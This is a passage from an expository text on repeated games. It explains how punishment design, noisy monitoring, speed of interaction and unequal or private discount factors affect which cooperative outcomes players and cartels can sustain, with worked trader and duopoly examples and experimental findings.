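A player who deviates during step 2 or 3 becomes the new offender, and step 2 starts again. Punishing may lower a player's payoff, but only for a fixed number of rounds, whereas a player who refuses to punish loses the bonus in every later round. When δ is close enough to 1, the bonus outweighs the loss from punishing. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, later weakened the condition to require only that no two players have payoffs identical apart from their scale and starting point.

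### Harsher punishments at a lower δ

The folk theorem concerns δ close to 1. At a given δ, what players can support depends on the harshest punishment they can credibly threaten. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988), the economist Dilip Abreu proved that each player has a worst equilibrium, at least when players do not randomise. He called the collection of these equilibria an optimal penal code. If the threat of a player's worst equilibrium does not deter a deviation, no credible threat will, so players lose nothing by using it against every offence. With n players, a full set of strategies then needs only n + 1 paths of play: the plan itself and one punishment for each player. If an offender deviates from the punishment, it starts again.

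The punishment therefore does not need to depend on the particular deviation. This simplification relies on the players moving at the same time. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) gives examples with sequential moves within a round in which players can support an outcome only by tailoring the punishment to the deviation.

In *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), Abreu applied the idea to competing firms. When all firms must act alike, the best punishment is a "stick" followed by a "carrot". The firms first flood the market and make heavy losses, then return to the most profitable agreement they can sustain. In *Repeated Games* (2006), Ray works through a small example of Abreu's with two firms, each choosing low, medium or high output. The table gives the row firm's payoff first, then the column firm's.

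| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| Medium | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| High | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The only one-shot equilibrium is for both firms to choose medium output and earn 7. They would like to hold output low and earn 10, but each could then get 15 by switching to medium. If they answer cheating with a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium, low output is stable when

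10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 7δ

or δ ≥ 5/8. At δ = 0.6, cheating is worth 10.2, so the agreement fails.

Suppose instead that after any deviation both firms choose high output for one round, losing 15 each, and then return to low output. This punishment has a normalised value of −15(1 − δ) + 10δ, which is 0 at δ = 0.6. At that δ, cheating on the agreement is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6, less than the 10 from low output. Each firm must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A firm that cuts its output in the punishment round gets 0 instead of −15, but the punishment then starts again. Refusing is therefore no better than complying if the punishment is worth at least 0, which holds for δ ≥ 0.6.

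Giving the offender and the other firm different roles can lower the required δ further. Suppose the offender produces low output and the other firm produces high output forever. The offender gets 0 and cannot do better against high output. The punishing firm gets 7 per period. It could get 15 once by choosing medium output, but it would then become the offender and get 0 from then on. It is willing to continue if 7 ≥ 15(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 8/15, about 0.53. A permanent punishment of 0 would deter cheating on the agreement at any δ from 1/3 upward, so the hard part is getting the punisher to carry it out. Kimmo Berg computed the harshest credible punishment in this game at each δ and found that the paths can be very long. As δ rises from 0.29 to 0.31, the offender's payoff moves up and down instead of falling steadily.

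None of this lowers the equilibrium threshold in the prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection already holds a player who cheats to the minmax payoff. The same is true of the firms that compete on price.

Punishments that hurt everyone face a further objection. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players who can talk after a defection may agree to skip such a punishment, and if they expect to do so, the threat does not deter defection. Two firms about to lose 15 each would both gain by calling off the flood, as would two traders locked into grim trigger by starting afresh.

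The traders can avoid the problem by making only the cheat pay. After an offence, the cheat sends an honest parcel while the victim sends a worthless one, and then both return to honesty. The victim gets 5 in that round and has no reason to skip it. The cheat gets 0 and then 3 in every later round, which is better than refusing if δ is at least 1/3. This punishment deters cheating if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 3δ²

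which holds from δ = 2/3 upward. Grim trigger needs only 1/2, so here the traders need more patience if their threat is to survive renegotiation.

### Splitting a payoff into today and a promise

There are infinitely many strategies, so checking them one at a time cannot show every equilibrium payoff possible at a given δ. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) looked for the set of equilibrium payoffs directly. They developed the method for players who see only noisy signals of each other's actions, but it is simplest when players see those actions exactly.

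Any normalised payoff v in a repeated game splits into two parts,

v = (1 − δ)u + δw

where u is today's payoff and w is the value promised from the next round on. A player will do as planned if v is at least (1 − δ) times the best payoff available today by deviating, plus δ times the value threatened for a deviation. For the promise and the threat to be credible, both must be equilibrium payoffs themselves.

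To avoid having to know the equilibrium payoffs before finding them, one can start with a candidate set of payoffs. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti called a set self-generating if every payoff in it splits in this way, with promises and threats that also belong to the set. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff, because the players can split today's promise again tomorrow, and so on without end. For the traders, the set containing only "3 each" and "1 each" is self-generating whenever δ is at least 1/2. They get 3 each by being honest today with a promise of 3 and a threat of 1, and 1 each by cheating today with a promise of 1 whatever happens.

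The set of equilibrium payoffs is the largest self-generating set. One can find it by starting with all feasible payoffs, removing those that cannot be supported by continuation payoffs in the current set, and repeating with what remains. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti also showed that continuation payoffs from the extreme points of the equilibrium set are enough to support every equilibrium payoff, which they called the "bang-bang" property.

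The method shows that traders with δ = 0.4 who do not randomise can never both be honest, even for a single month. Suppose the plan is for both to be honest this month. Honesty gives each trader 0.6 × 3 + 0.4w, where w is the payoff promised from next month on. Cheating gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 if mutual defection follows, so each trader needs a promise of at least 4. The two promises would add up to at least 8, but no plan gives the traders more than 6 between them.

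The method also confirms that these traders can take turns cheating. If only the seller cheats this month, the seller needs no promise. The buyer gets 0 for an honest parcel and could get 1 by cheating too, so the buyer needs a promise of at least 2.5. Being due to cheat next month is worth 5/1.4, or about 3.57, which is enough.

### The prisoner's dilemma as δ rises

Stahl (1991), in *The Graph of Prisoners' Dilemma Supergame Payoffs*, studied how the set of equilibrium payoffs changes with δ when players can coordinate on a shared random signal. In the traders' game, the set changes in two jumps. The table assumes that the traders have such a signal and do not otherwise randomise.

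| δ | What can happen in a month | Highest combined payoff | Most that one trader can average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both cheat | 2 | 1 |
| From 1/4 to just under 1/2 | Both cheat, or exactly one does | 5 | 4 |
| 1/2 or more | Anything | 6 | 4.33 |

From δ = 1/2 upward, the traders can support every payoff that the folk theorem allows, so more patience adds no further payoffs. The middle range of δ runs from ℓ/(1 + g) to g/(1 + g) and exists only when ℓ is smaller than g. *Construction of Subgame-Perfect Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Berg and Schoenmakers, 2017) finds that players who randomise over their own actions can reach some payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma at much lower δ.

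Without a shared signal, the pattern is less regular. In *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2000) calculated the most that one player can get in an efficient equilibrium, where neither player can gain without the other losing. For a game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, in which g and ℓ are both 1, the maximum is 1.5. This leaves the other player with the minmax payoff of 0.

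At δ = 1/2, the favoured player reaches the ceiling of 1.5 by defecting on the other once, after which both cooperate forever. As δ rises, that single defection counts for less, and the favoured player's payoff, 2 − δ, falls to 1.3 at δ = 0.7. At δ = 1/√2, about 0.707, the favoured player can defect exactly twice at the start, and the payoff jumps back to 1.5. From δ = 3/4 upward, the player can always reach the ceiling. Between 1/√2 and 3/4, the player can reach it at some values of δ, but values at which the player cannot lie arbitrarily close to every point in the range. Greater patience can therefore lower a player's maximum payoff from an efficient equilibrium.

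### What more patience adds

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at every δ, so the folk theorem does not show that patient players will cooperate, though people often read it that way. Patience also makes other bad outcomes possible.

Suppose the seller cheats every month for a while and the buyer keeps sending honest parcels, after which both are honest forever. If either departs from this plan, both cheat from then on. With n months of cheating ahead, the buyer can expect 3δⁿ from going along and 1 from refusing. The buyer will therefore put up with 13 months of cheating at δ = 0.92 and 109 months, or just over nine years, at δ = 0.99. The more the buyer values later honest trade, the longer the seller can exploit the buyer in equilibrium.

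In other games, patient players can all end up worse off than if they had played only once. In Abreu's example, the stick-and-carrot punishment is itself an equilibrium. At δ = 0.6, firms that begin with it earn an average of 0 each, compared with 7 in the one-shot equilibrium. Firms that compete on price can even sustain a price above the monopoly price, which hurts both them and their customers. Ray shows that n firms can sustain such a price if δ ≥ 1 − λ/n, where λ is their joint profit as a share of monopoly profit. Two firms with δ = 0.75 can sustain a price so high that they together earn only half of what a monopolist would. Ray concludes that the folk theorem ends up "explaining too much".

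Rasmusen (1992) showed that subgame perfection places almost no limits on what players do over a finite stretch of an infinite game, which makes the theory hard to test against behaviour. If two patient traders cheat each other for a year, an observer cannot conclude that they are out of equilibrium, because their plan may be to start cooperating in the thirteenth month.

The theorem also establishes little about players with a particular δ, because it guarantees only that some d below 1 exists for each set of payoffs. That d could be 0.5 or 0.9999. In *Critical Discount Factor Values in Discounted Supergames*, Berg and Kärki (2018) calculated how patient players must be to reach everything the folk theorem allows in symmetric games with two players and two actions. The required patience is not very high in many of these games, but it is extreme in some. They also found that a small change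 in the stage-game payoffs can dramatically alter what players can support. Players cannot always become more patient to meet the requirement. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) points out that one usually cannot move δ closer to 1 when it is the probability that the same players will meet again.

### Selection by evolution

With so many equilibria, some theorists turned to evolution to choose among them. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, any small group that tries something else does worse. They hoped that mutual defection would fail this test and cooperation would pass it.

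Patience does make mutual defection easier to dislodge. Suppose everyone in a large population of traders always defects, until a fraction k of them switches to grim trigger, and that traders meet at random. The newcomers lose ℓ in the first round against a defector but cooperate forever with each other. They do better than the defectors if

k > ℓ(1 − δ)/[1 − (1 + g − ℓ)(1 − δ)]

This is one half at δ = 0.6 (the traders' risk-dominance threshold), about 6 percent at δ = 0.9 and 0.5 percent at δ = 0.99. But it is above zero at every δ below 1, so a single newcomer always does worse than the defectors.

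Cooperative populations have a different weakness, which is that unconditional cooperators can spread in them by chance. Where everyone else uses grim trigger, a trader who always cooperates earns as much as the rest because there is nobody to punish, so nothing stops the number of such traders from growing. At δ = 0.9, once they make up more than about 44 percent of the population, a newcomer who always defects earns more than anyone else. At δ = 0.99 the threshold is still just under 50 percent, so even very patient populations are vulnerable.

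Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if future payoffs matter enough. Any strategy includes instructions for situations that never arise while everyone uses it, and a rival that differs only in those instructions does equally well. Such rivals can spread by chance and make it possible for other strategies to invade.

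Occasional mistakes make those situations arise, so that different instructions lead to different payoffs. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin used this in 1990 to show that if mistakes are rare, strategies have limited complexity and players do not discount, then any evolutionarily stable strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma must lead to cooperation almost all the time. Because the result assumes no discounting, it provides no threshold for δ.

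## Noisy observation and faster interaction, 1984 to 2007

Every threshold so far assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that players see exactly what the others did. Under imperfect monitoring, players see only signals that depend partly on chance, so they sometimes suspect a partner who cooperated or fail to notice one who cheated.

### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that sell the same product and each choose how much to produce. No firm can see the others' output, but all of them see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms hold output down to keep the price high, and agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to the output of the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of periods, then resume the agreement. A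 firm that overproduces earns more now but makes such a price war more likely.

In equilibrium, no firm ever overproduces. Each firm can work out that the others have no reason to cheat, so they all know that a low price is caused by weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they did not respond to low prices, every firm would gain by overproducing. As in Friedman's theorem, the punishment is credible because it is the one-shot equilibrium.

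Green and Porter showed that a working cartel can produce such price wars, and they believed that American rail freight in the 1880s was an example. Economists had usually taken price wars as a sign that a cartel had broken down, and some argued that the authorities had no need to act in markets where cartels kept failing. In Green and Porter's hypothetical industry, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the railways.

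### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the traders can no longer tell what the other sent. Both read a monthly report from the carrier, which records whether something went wrong on the route but not whose parcel was involved. Let f be the chance of a bad report when both traders are honest (the false-alarm rate), and h the chance when one has cheated. The payoffs T, R, P and S are now averages, so traders can learn no more from their own earnings than from the report.

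The traders start out honest and cheat forever after the first bad report. In normalised payoffs, where mutual honesty is worth 1 and mutual cheating 0, the value V of being in the honest phase is

V = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − f)V

which gives V = (1 − δ)/[1 − δ(1 − f)]. A trader who cheats gains (1 − δ)g now and raises the chance of losing V from f to h. Honesty is therefore at least as good if (1 − δ)g ≤ δ(h − f)V, or

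δ ≥ g/[g(1 − f) + h − f]

With f = 0 and h = 1, this is the familiar g/(1 + g), or 1/2 for the traders. With f = 0.1 and h = 0.9, it rises to about 0.59.

Noise also lowers the value of cooperation. At δ = 0.75, the plan is worth about 2.54 per month in the original payoffs, compared with 3 when the traders see everything. At δ = 0.99 it is worth only 1.18, because the first false alarm comes after ten months on average and the punishment never ends. A milder punishment is better. At δ = 0.75, three months of mutual cheating are enough to deter cheating, and the plan's value rises to 2.70.

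The best the traders can do, if they always act alike, is to make the punishment just severe enough. Let D be the average fall in value after a bad report. Cheating only just fails to pay when (1 − δ)g = δ(h − f)D. False alarms cost honest traders δfD per round on average, which equals (1 − δ)gf/(h − f). The highest possible value is then

1 − gf/(h − f)

The discount factor no longer appears in the expression. With f = 0.1 and h = 0.9, the highest value is 0.875, or 2.75 in the original payoffs, and the players cannot recover the missing 0.25 however patient they are. In the table, h stays at 0.9.

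| False-alarm rate f | Lowest δ for cooperation | Highest payoff per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 2.75 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 2.43 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 2.00 |
| 45% or more | None | 1.00 |

Cooperation is possible at some δ only if h/f is greater than 1 + g. For the traders, this means a bad report must be more than twice as likely after cheating as after honesty.

### What speed does to δ

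If the relationship is certain to continue, a round of length Δ has a discount factor of δ = e^(−rΔ). The table sets the rate of impatience r at 5 percent a year. Its last column gives δ/(1 − δ), the largest g at which grim trigger still sustains cooperation under perfect monitoring.

| Length of a round | δ | Largest g |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.951 | 19.5 |
| One day | 0.99986 | about 7,300 |
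| One second | 0.9999999984 | about 631 million |

Shorter rounds shrink all payoffs in proportion, so g does not change. On these figures, players who act every second, as trading programs can, are patient enough to sustain almost any cooperation.

The traders are equally patient in every row, and the largest temptation they can resist is always worth about 20 years of cooperation. Shorter rounds help sustain cooperation because a cheat has only one round before the others respond, and there is very little to gain from cheating for one second. This assumes that the others notice within that second. If information arrives at a fixed rate per day, they also receive less of it in a shorter round.

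### Good news and bad news

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: making players more patient, shortening the time they hold each action fixed, and shortening the delay before they receive accumulated information. Under imperfect monitoring, more patience always makes more cooperation possible, but when players are already patient, shortening either the time actions are fixed or the information delay makes less cooperation possible.

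Their model is a prisoner's dilemma in which one kind of signal arrives at random moments. The signal is bad news if defection makes it more frequent and good news if defection makes it rarer.

Suppose the carrier notifies both traders whenever something goes wrong, which happens on average 0.1 times a month if both are honest and 0.9 times if one cheats. If they trade every second, hardly any round contains more than one notice, so they have to react to single notices. A notice is nine times as likely after cheating however short the round is, and the highest payoff is again 2.75. If they trade monthly, they can wait for stronger evidence and punish only after three or more notices in the same month. That happens in about 6 percent of months if one trader cheats and about one month in 6,500 if neither does. Their payoff is then just under 3.

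Now suppose the carrier instead sends notices of successful deliveries, on average 2 a month if both traders are honest and 0.5 if one cheats. The strongest sign of cheating is then a round with no notices, which has probability e^(−2Δ) if both are honest and e^(−0.5Δ) if one cheats, where Δ is the length of a round in months. Silence is therefore e^(1.5Δ) times as likely after cheating, and that ratio exceeds 2 only if a round lasts longer than about two weeks. The traders can earn 2.90 each with two-month rounds and 2.43 with monthly rounds. With weekly rounds they can't cooperate at all, however patient they are, because a week without a notice is common even when both are honest.

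Delaying reports can restore cooperation here. If the traders exchange parcels daily but the carrier delivers its notices in a bundle every two months, they can choose to punish only if the bundle is empty. A single decision about whether to punish then deters cheating on all 60 days, and the traders risk one false alarm instead of 60. If they discount the future at 5 percent a year, they can earn about 2.35 each, compared with 1 if they see the notices daily.

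### When information arrives continuously

In 2007, Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved a stronger negative result. They returned to two firms that choose quantities and see only a noisy price. As the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the most the firms can earn falls to what they would earn in the one-shot equilibrium. The result needs three assumptions:

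- New information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- The firms can change their output quickly in response.
- The public signal depends only on total output, so it does not reveal who overproduced.

An average price is noisier when it is taken over a shorter period. Suppose the carrier gives the traders a continuously changing quality score, and one trader's cheating lowers the score's yearly average by two standard deviations. The same cheating lowers the monthly average by only 0.58 standard deviations and the weekly average by 0.28. The table gives the best payoff at 5 percent annual impatience if the traders always act alike and do not randomise.

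| Exchanges per year | δ | Highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.951 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 2.90 |
| 12 | 0.996 | 2.59 |
| 52 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

A very low weekly score would still be good evidence of cheating, but such scores are too rare to deter anyone. If the traders set the cutoff high enough to deter cheating, the losses from false alarms exceed the gains from cooperation. In general, as rounds get shorter, the gain from cheating in one round shrinks in proportion to the round's length, while the chance of a false alarm shrinks more slowly, roughly with the square root of the length.

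Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why the traders cannot keep the advantages of slow trade by ignoring the weekly scores and judging each other on the whole year. A firm that has seen a high price early in the review period knows that it will probably pass the review, so it can safely overproduce later. Each firm also expects the other to cut back if prices start low, which makes overproducing at the start more attractive.

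Payments between the firms do not help either. If firm A must compensate firm B when the price is low, B gains by overproducing to bring the price down. Collusion becomes possible again in some cases where only one firm can be tempted to overproduce, for example when the other already produces at full capacity.

In a numerical example with two firms, half the monopoly profit is 12.5 percent more than a firm earns in the one-shot equilibrium. With an interest rate of 10 percent and 100 decisions a year, collusion can raise the firms' profits by at most 1.5 percent. Less frequent decisions allow more collusion, up to a point. When decisions are very rare, collusion is hard to sustain because a firm that cheats profits for a long time before the other firm responds.

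The members of a cartel of lysine producers first tried to keep to a target price, but quarrelled about who was responsible when the price fell. They then had a trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and any company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. The members could identify a cheat from these figures, which came in batches instead of continuously.

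### Patience with fixed information

In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved that the folk theorem can still hold when everyone sees only a noisy public signal. The main condition is that players can choose actions for which no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by another.

This condition lets the players punish a suspect by rewarding somebody else, so a false alarm moves payoffs between players instead of destroying them. The carrier's bad reports do not meet the condition because they are equally likely whichever trader cheated, so the traders could not recover the missing 0.25. If each report showed which parcel was bad, very patient traders could each get as close to 3 as they liked.

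The theorem is consistent with the results on speed because it keeps the signals in each round the same while δ rises. That describes players who become more patient or expect to meet for longer. Shortening the round also raises δ, but it changes the signals too. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's duopoly, if the length of a round stays fixed and the interest rate falls towards zero, the firms come close to full monopoly profits.

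Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, put both effects into one formula. They measure how detectable a deviation is by

χ² = Σ (p − p′)²/p

where p is the probability of each signal if the player follows the plan, p′ is its probability after the deviation, and the sum runs over all signals. In any equilibrium, the average gain a player could make in the stage game by deviating is at most

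√[δ/(1 − δ) × χ² × variance of the player's payoffs]

If χ² is very small compared with 1 − δ, the players can do little more than play the stage game's equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1 and a separate signal of each player's action that is right 51 percent of the time, players with δ = 0.99 can average at most half the payoff from full cooperation. With δ = 0.999, they can average at most 87.5 percent of it.

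When information arrives at a steady rate, whether continuously or in sudden events, both χ² and 1 − δ shrink in proportion to the length of a round, so their ratio depends on how fast information arrives compared with the rate of impatience, and hardly at all on how often the players act. A high enough ratio allows cooperation however often the players act if there are separate signals about each player, but very frequent play can destroy cooperation if a single signal covers everybody. Therefore, unless the players can see each other's actions almost perfectly every second, the δ of 0.9999999984 for one-second rounds is not good evidence that cooperation is possible.

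### Laboratory evidence

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*, tested how the speed of interaction affects collusion among human subjects. When subjects could not communicate, they rarely colluded, and how quickly they could change their actions made no significant difference. When they could talk at the start of a match, they colluded more at every speed, and significantly more at the intermediate speed than at either extreme. This fits the prediction that collusion peaks between very slow and very fast interaction. The results without communication don't support that prediction, though there was little collusion for speed to affect.

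Dal Bó and Fréchette found that many experimental subjects cooperate in the first round despite noisy public signals, although in some settings few pairs still cooperate in the last. The effect of noise depends on the experiment's design. Aoyagi and Fréchette gave subjects a signal similar to a market price, and cooperation and earnings fell as the noise increased. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8 in most of their treatments and found no such fall in earnings.

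Signals can also be private, so players do not know what the others have seen and cannot easily agree on when to punish. In an experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette with δ = 0.9, noisy signals were wrong 10 percent of the time, which had little effect on cooperation. Late in the sessions, 65 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round under perfect monitoring, 73 percent with noisy public signals and 61 percent with noisy private ones.

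Cooperation fell when private signals were much noisier. Matsushima and Toyama used δ = 0.967 and a small temptation to defect (g = 0.2). First-round cooperation was 78.1 percent when signals were right nine times in ten and 43.8 percent when they were right six times in ten. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that 43.1 percent would cooperate with these payoffs if they played only once, so at the lower accuracy the high δ seems to have raised cooperation hardly at all. Feinberg and Snyder sometimes replaced subjects' payoffs with the sucker's payoff. Cooperation was 68 percent when they told subjects afterwards which payoffs they had changed and 21 percent when they did not, but only 16 people took part.

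People also change their strategies when signals are noisy. Averaged over several studies, the share of subjects using strategies that begin by cooperating and are more complex than grim trigger or tit for tat rose from 14.6 percent under perfect monitoring to 51 percent with noisy public signals. Many of these strategies reduce the harm from false alarms by waiting for two or three bad signals before punishing, or by returning to cooperation after a punishment. With private signals, people waited just as long before punishing but were less willing to forgive once they had started.

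## Players with different or unknown discount factors, 1999 to 2026

The thresholds so far assume that all players share one discount factor and know it. Real players often have different discount factors. One firm may borrow at a higher interest rate than its rival, and one partner may expect to leave sooner than the other.

### One impatient trader

If the traders differ in patience, each trader's own δ must meet the grim trigger threshold of 1/2. Traders use their own δ to weigh the gain from cheating against later losses, so one trader's patience cannot make up for the other's impatience. Suppose the seller has δ = 0.4 and the buyer has δ = 0.95. The average is 0.675, but the seller will still cheat, because at δ = 0.4 cheating is worth 3.4 and steady honesty is worth 3.

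These traders can still cooperate part of the time. Suppose both are honest in odd months, only the seller cheats in even months, and any departure from this plan leads to permanent mutual cheating. In an odd month, following the plan is worth about 3.57 to the seller, compared with 3.4 from cheating, and about 1.54 to the buyer, compared with 1.2 from cheating. In an even month, the buyer gets 1.46 from following the plan and 1 from refusing. The buyer in effect accepts being cheated in even months in exchange for the seller's honesty in odd months. The plan works if the buyer's δ is at least about 0.84.

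### Trading early payoffs for later ones

Unlike players with a common δ, players with different discount factors can create value by swapping gains now for gains later, because they disagree about how much each round matters. Lehrer and Pauzner showed this in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (1999).

Suppose the seller has δ = 0.8 and the buyer has δ = 0.95. The first five months carry 67 percent of the total weight for the seller, but only 23 percent for the buyer. Both can gain if the seller does better early and the buyer does better later. Let the seller cheat an honest buyer for five months, and the buyer cheat an honest seller for ever after. The normalised values are

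Seller: 5(1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 3.36

Buyer: 5 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 3.87

Both traders get more than the 3 from steady honesty.

However, the plan is not an equilibrium, because from the sixth month on the seller expects 0 every month and can secure 1 by cheating too. No threat can prevent this, because 1 is the seller's minmax payoff. The buyer can foresee that the seller will cheat. Five months of 0 followed by 1 forever are worth only 0.77 to the buyer, who does better by cheating from the start. Greater patience would not make the plan an equilibrium, since an endless run of zeros is worth 0 at every δ.

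A more modest trade can work. The seller cheats for three months. The traders then repeat a three-month cycle in which only the buyer cheats in the first month and both are honest in the other two. If either trader departs from this plan, both cheat forever. The seller's value is about 3.35 and the buyer's about 3.17, so both still do better than with steady honesty. The seller's remaining payoffs are never worth less than 1.77, and neither trader ever gains by cheating out of turn.

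### The limit on such trades

In any equilibrium, each player's remaining payoffs must be worth at least the minmax payoff at the start of every round. Game theorists call a plan that meets this requirement sequentially individually rational. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that for two very patient players, this requirement is essentially the only restriction. Their proof lets both discount factors approach 1 while keeping the ratio of the discount rates fixed, which is roughly what happens when rounds become shorter.

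Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, work out which payoffs are possible if one can choose the discount factors freely. If the traders could sign binding contracts, they could reach any pair of payoffs between 0 and 5, even 4.9 each. Both would have to be very patient, and the buyer much more patient than the seller. The seller would cheat first, for long enough to collect nearly all the value the seller cares about, and the buyer would cheat from then on.

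Without contracts, the less patient trader can still get almost 5, but the more patient one can get at most 4.33. In any equilibrium, the seller's payoffs from each month on are worth at least 1 at the seller's own δ. They are still worth at least 1 at the buyer's higher δ, because a higher δ only shifts weight towards later months. When both traders' payoffs are valued at this same δ, the two values are an average of stage-game payoffs, and any such average that gives the seller at least 1 gives the buyer at most 4.33.

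With more players, the highest average payoff each can get in equilibrium depends on their rank in patience. In one of Dasgupta and Ghosh's examples, three players each choose "right" or "wrong". If exactly one chooses "right", that player gets 2 and the others lose 0.5 each. Otherwise everyone gets 0. The least patient player can average up to 2, the next up to 1.5 and the most patient up to 1. Payoffs of 1.9, 1.4 and 0.9 are possible, but only if the least patient player gets 1.9 and the most patient gets 0.9. Payoffs of 0.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are impossible whatever the players' discount factors.

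*A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Takahashi, 2012) extended the folk theorem to more than two players. The theorem requires that no two players have equivalent preferences over the whole repeated game. This is easier to satisfy than the usual condition on the stage game, because players with identical stage-game payoffs still rank payoff streams differently if their discount factors differ. Guéron and colleagues showed in 2011 that unequal discounting restores the folk theorem even in Fudenberg and Maskin's game, which has three players with identical payoffs.

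In *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, Sugaya (2015) proved a folk theorem for any number of players who have different discount factors and see only noisy public signals. The signals must meet the same conditions as under equal discounting. Punishments are harder to calculate because changing the promised payoffs shifts each player's present value by a different proportion, rather than by the same proportion as when players share one δ. The theorem also keeps the full dimensionality condition on the stage game. Whether unequal patience can replace that condition under noisy monitoring was still open in 2015.

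Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, showed that letting players coordinate on a shared random signal affects which payoffs they can reach. Lehrer and Pauzner had allowed such a signal and asserted that it made no difference. In Salonen and Vartiainen's example, a patient and an impatient player receive one indivisible prize per round between them. Without the signal, for some pairs of discount factors, the set of payoffs the two can reach has a gap between any two points. A tiny change in what the patient player must receive can then cause a jump in the most that the impatient player can get.

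This matters less for ordinary cooperation. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that for any payoffs strictly inside the range of the standard folk theorem, there is a bound below 1 such that players can support those payoffs whenever every player's δ exceeds it. The players need no random signal, and their discount factors can differ in any way above that bound.

Fujishige and Chen (2013) showed that two players with different discount factors can generally reach a larger set of payoffs when the horizon is longer, because they can time their trades more flexibly. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) describes how, in games with overlapping generations, players with the same discount factor can also trade over time if they are at different stages of life.

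### Unequal patience in the laboratory

In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) tested whether people make such trades. Their 204 participants played a coordination game in pairs. If they coordinated on either of two outcomes, one player got 6 points and the other got 1, and the outcome determined who got the 6. If they failed to coordinate, both got 0.

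The experimenters gave each participant their own continuation probability of 30, 40 or 90 percent. Pairs played in blocks of 12 rounds without knowing whether either player's participation had already ended. Players earned points only for the rounds before their own participation ended. This design let two people with different effective discount factors keep playing each other. Each participant played ten matches with changing partners, and each pair could chat freely before a match. The table covers the last five matches. In a trade, one player gets the 6 points for the first one to three rounds and the other gets them from then on.

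| Continuation probabilities | Participants | Pairs taking turns | Pairs trading early for later payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 42 | 53% | 19% |
| 90% and 90% | 46 | 91% | 0% |
| 40% and 30% | 56 | 39% | 22% |
| 90% and 30% | 60 | 1% | 93% |

When one player had a 90 percent chance of continuing and the other 30 percent, the pair's total earnings were highest if the impatient player got the 6 points for exactly two rounds. Most pairs that traded used three rounds instead, which lowered the sum of their normalised values only slightly, from about 10.6 to 10.5. Taking turns, starting with the impatient player, would have given a total of only 8.2.

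A small difference in patience also helped pairs agree on who should go first. When both players had a 30 percent chance of continuing, each badly wanted the 6 points in the first round, and 10 percent of their conversations ended without agreement. When one player's chance was 40 percent instead, fewer than 1 percent ended that way. The less patient player nearly always went first, and coordination failures were significantly less frequent.

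The experiment shows that people recognise the gains from trading over time, but it gives them little reason to break their promises. Either way of coordinating is an equilibrium of the stage game, so a player who expects the other to follow the agreement cannot gain by breaking it in any round. The impatient player also gives up very little, having only a 2.7 percent chance of still earning points in the fourth round. In a prisoner's dilemma, the player who has already collected the early payoffs would be tempted to cheat, as the seller was in the sixth month. Agranov and colleagues saw no broken agreements to trade when the players' chances were 90 and 30 percent, so they could not observe how people would respond to one.

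### When each player's patience is private

A trader who passes the threshold may still cheat if the other trader seems too impatient to be honest. In *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, Maor and Solan (2018) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players know their own δ but not each other's. They allowed each player two strategies, grim trigger and "always defect", and asked which players would choose grim trigger in equilibrium.

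Let q be the probability, in one trader's view, that the other uses grim trigger. In normalised payoffs, using grim trigger yields a total of 1/(1 − δ) if the other does so too, and −ℓ if the other always defects. Always defecting yields 1 + g in the first case and 0 in the second. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good if

q/(1 − δ) − (1 − q)ℓ ≥ q(1 + g)

Solving for q gives

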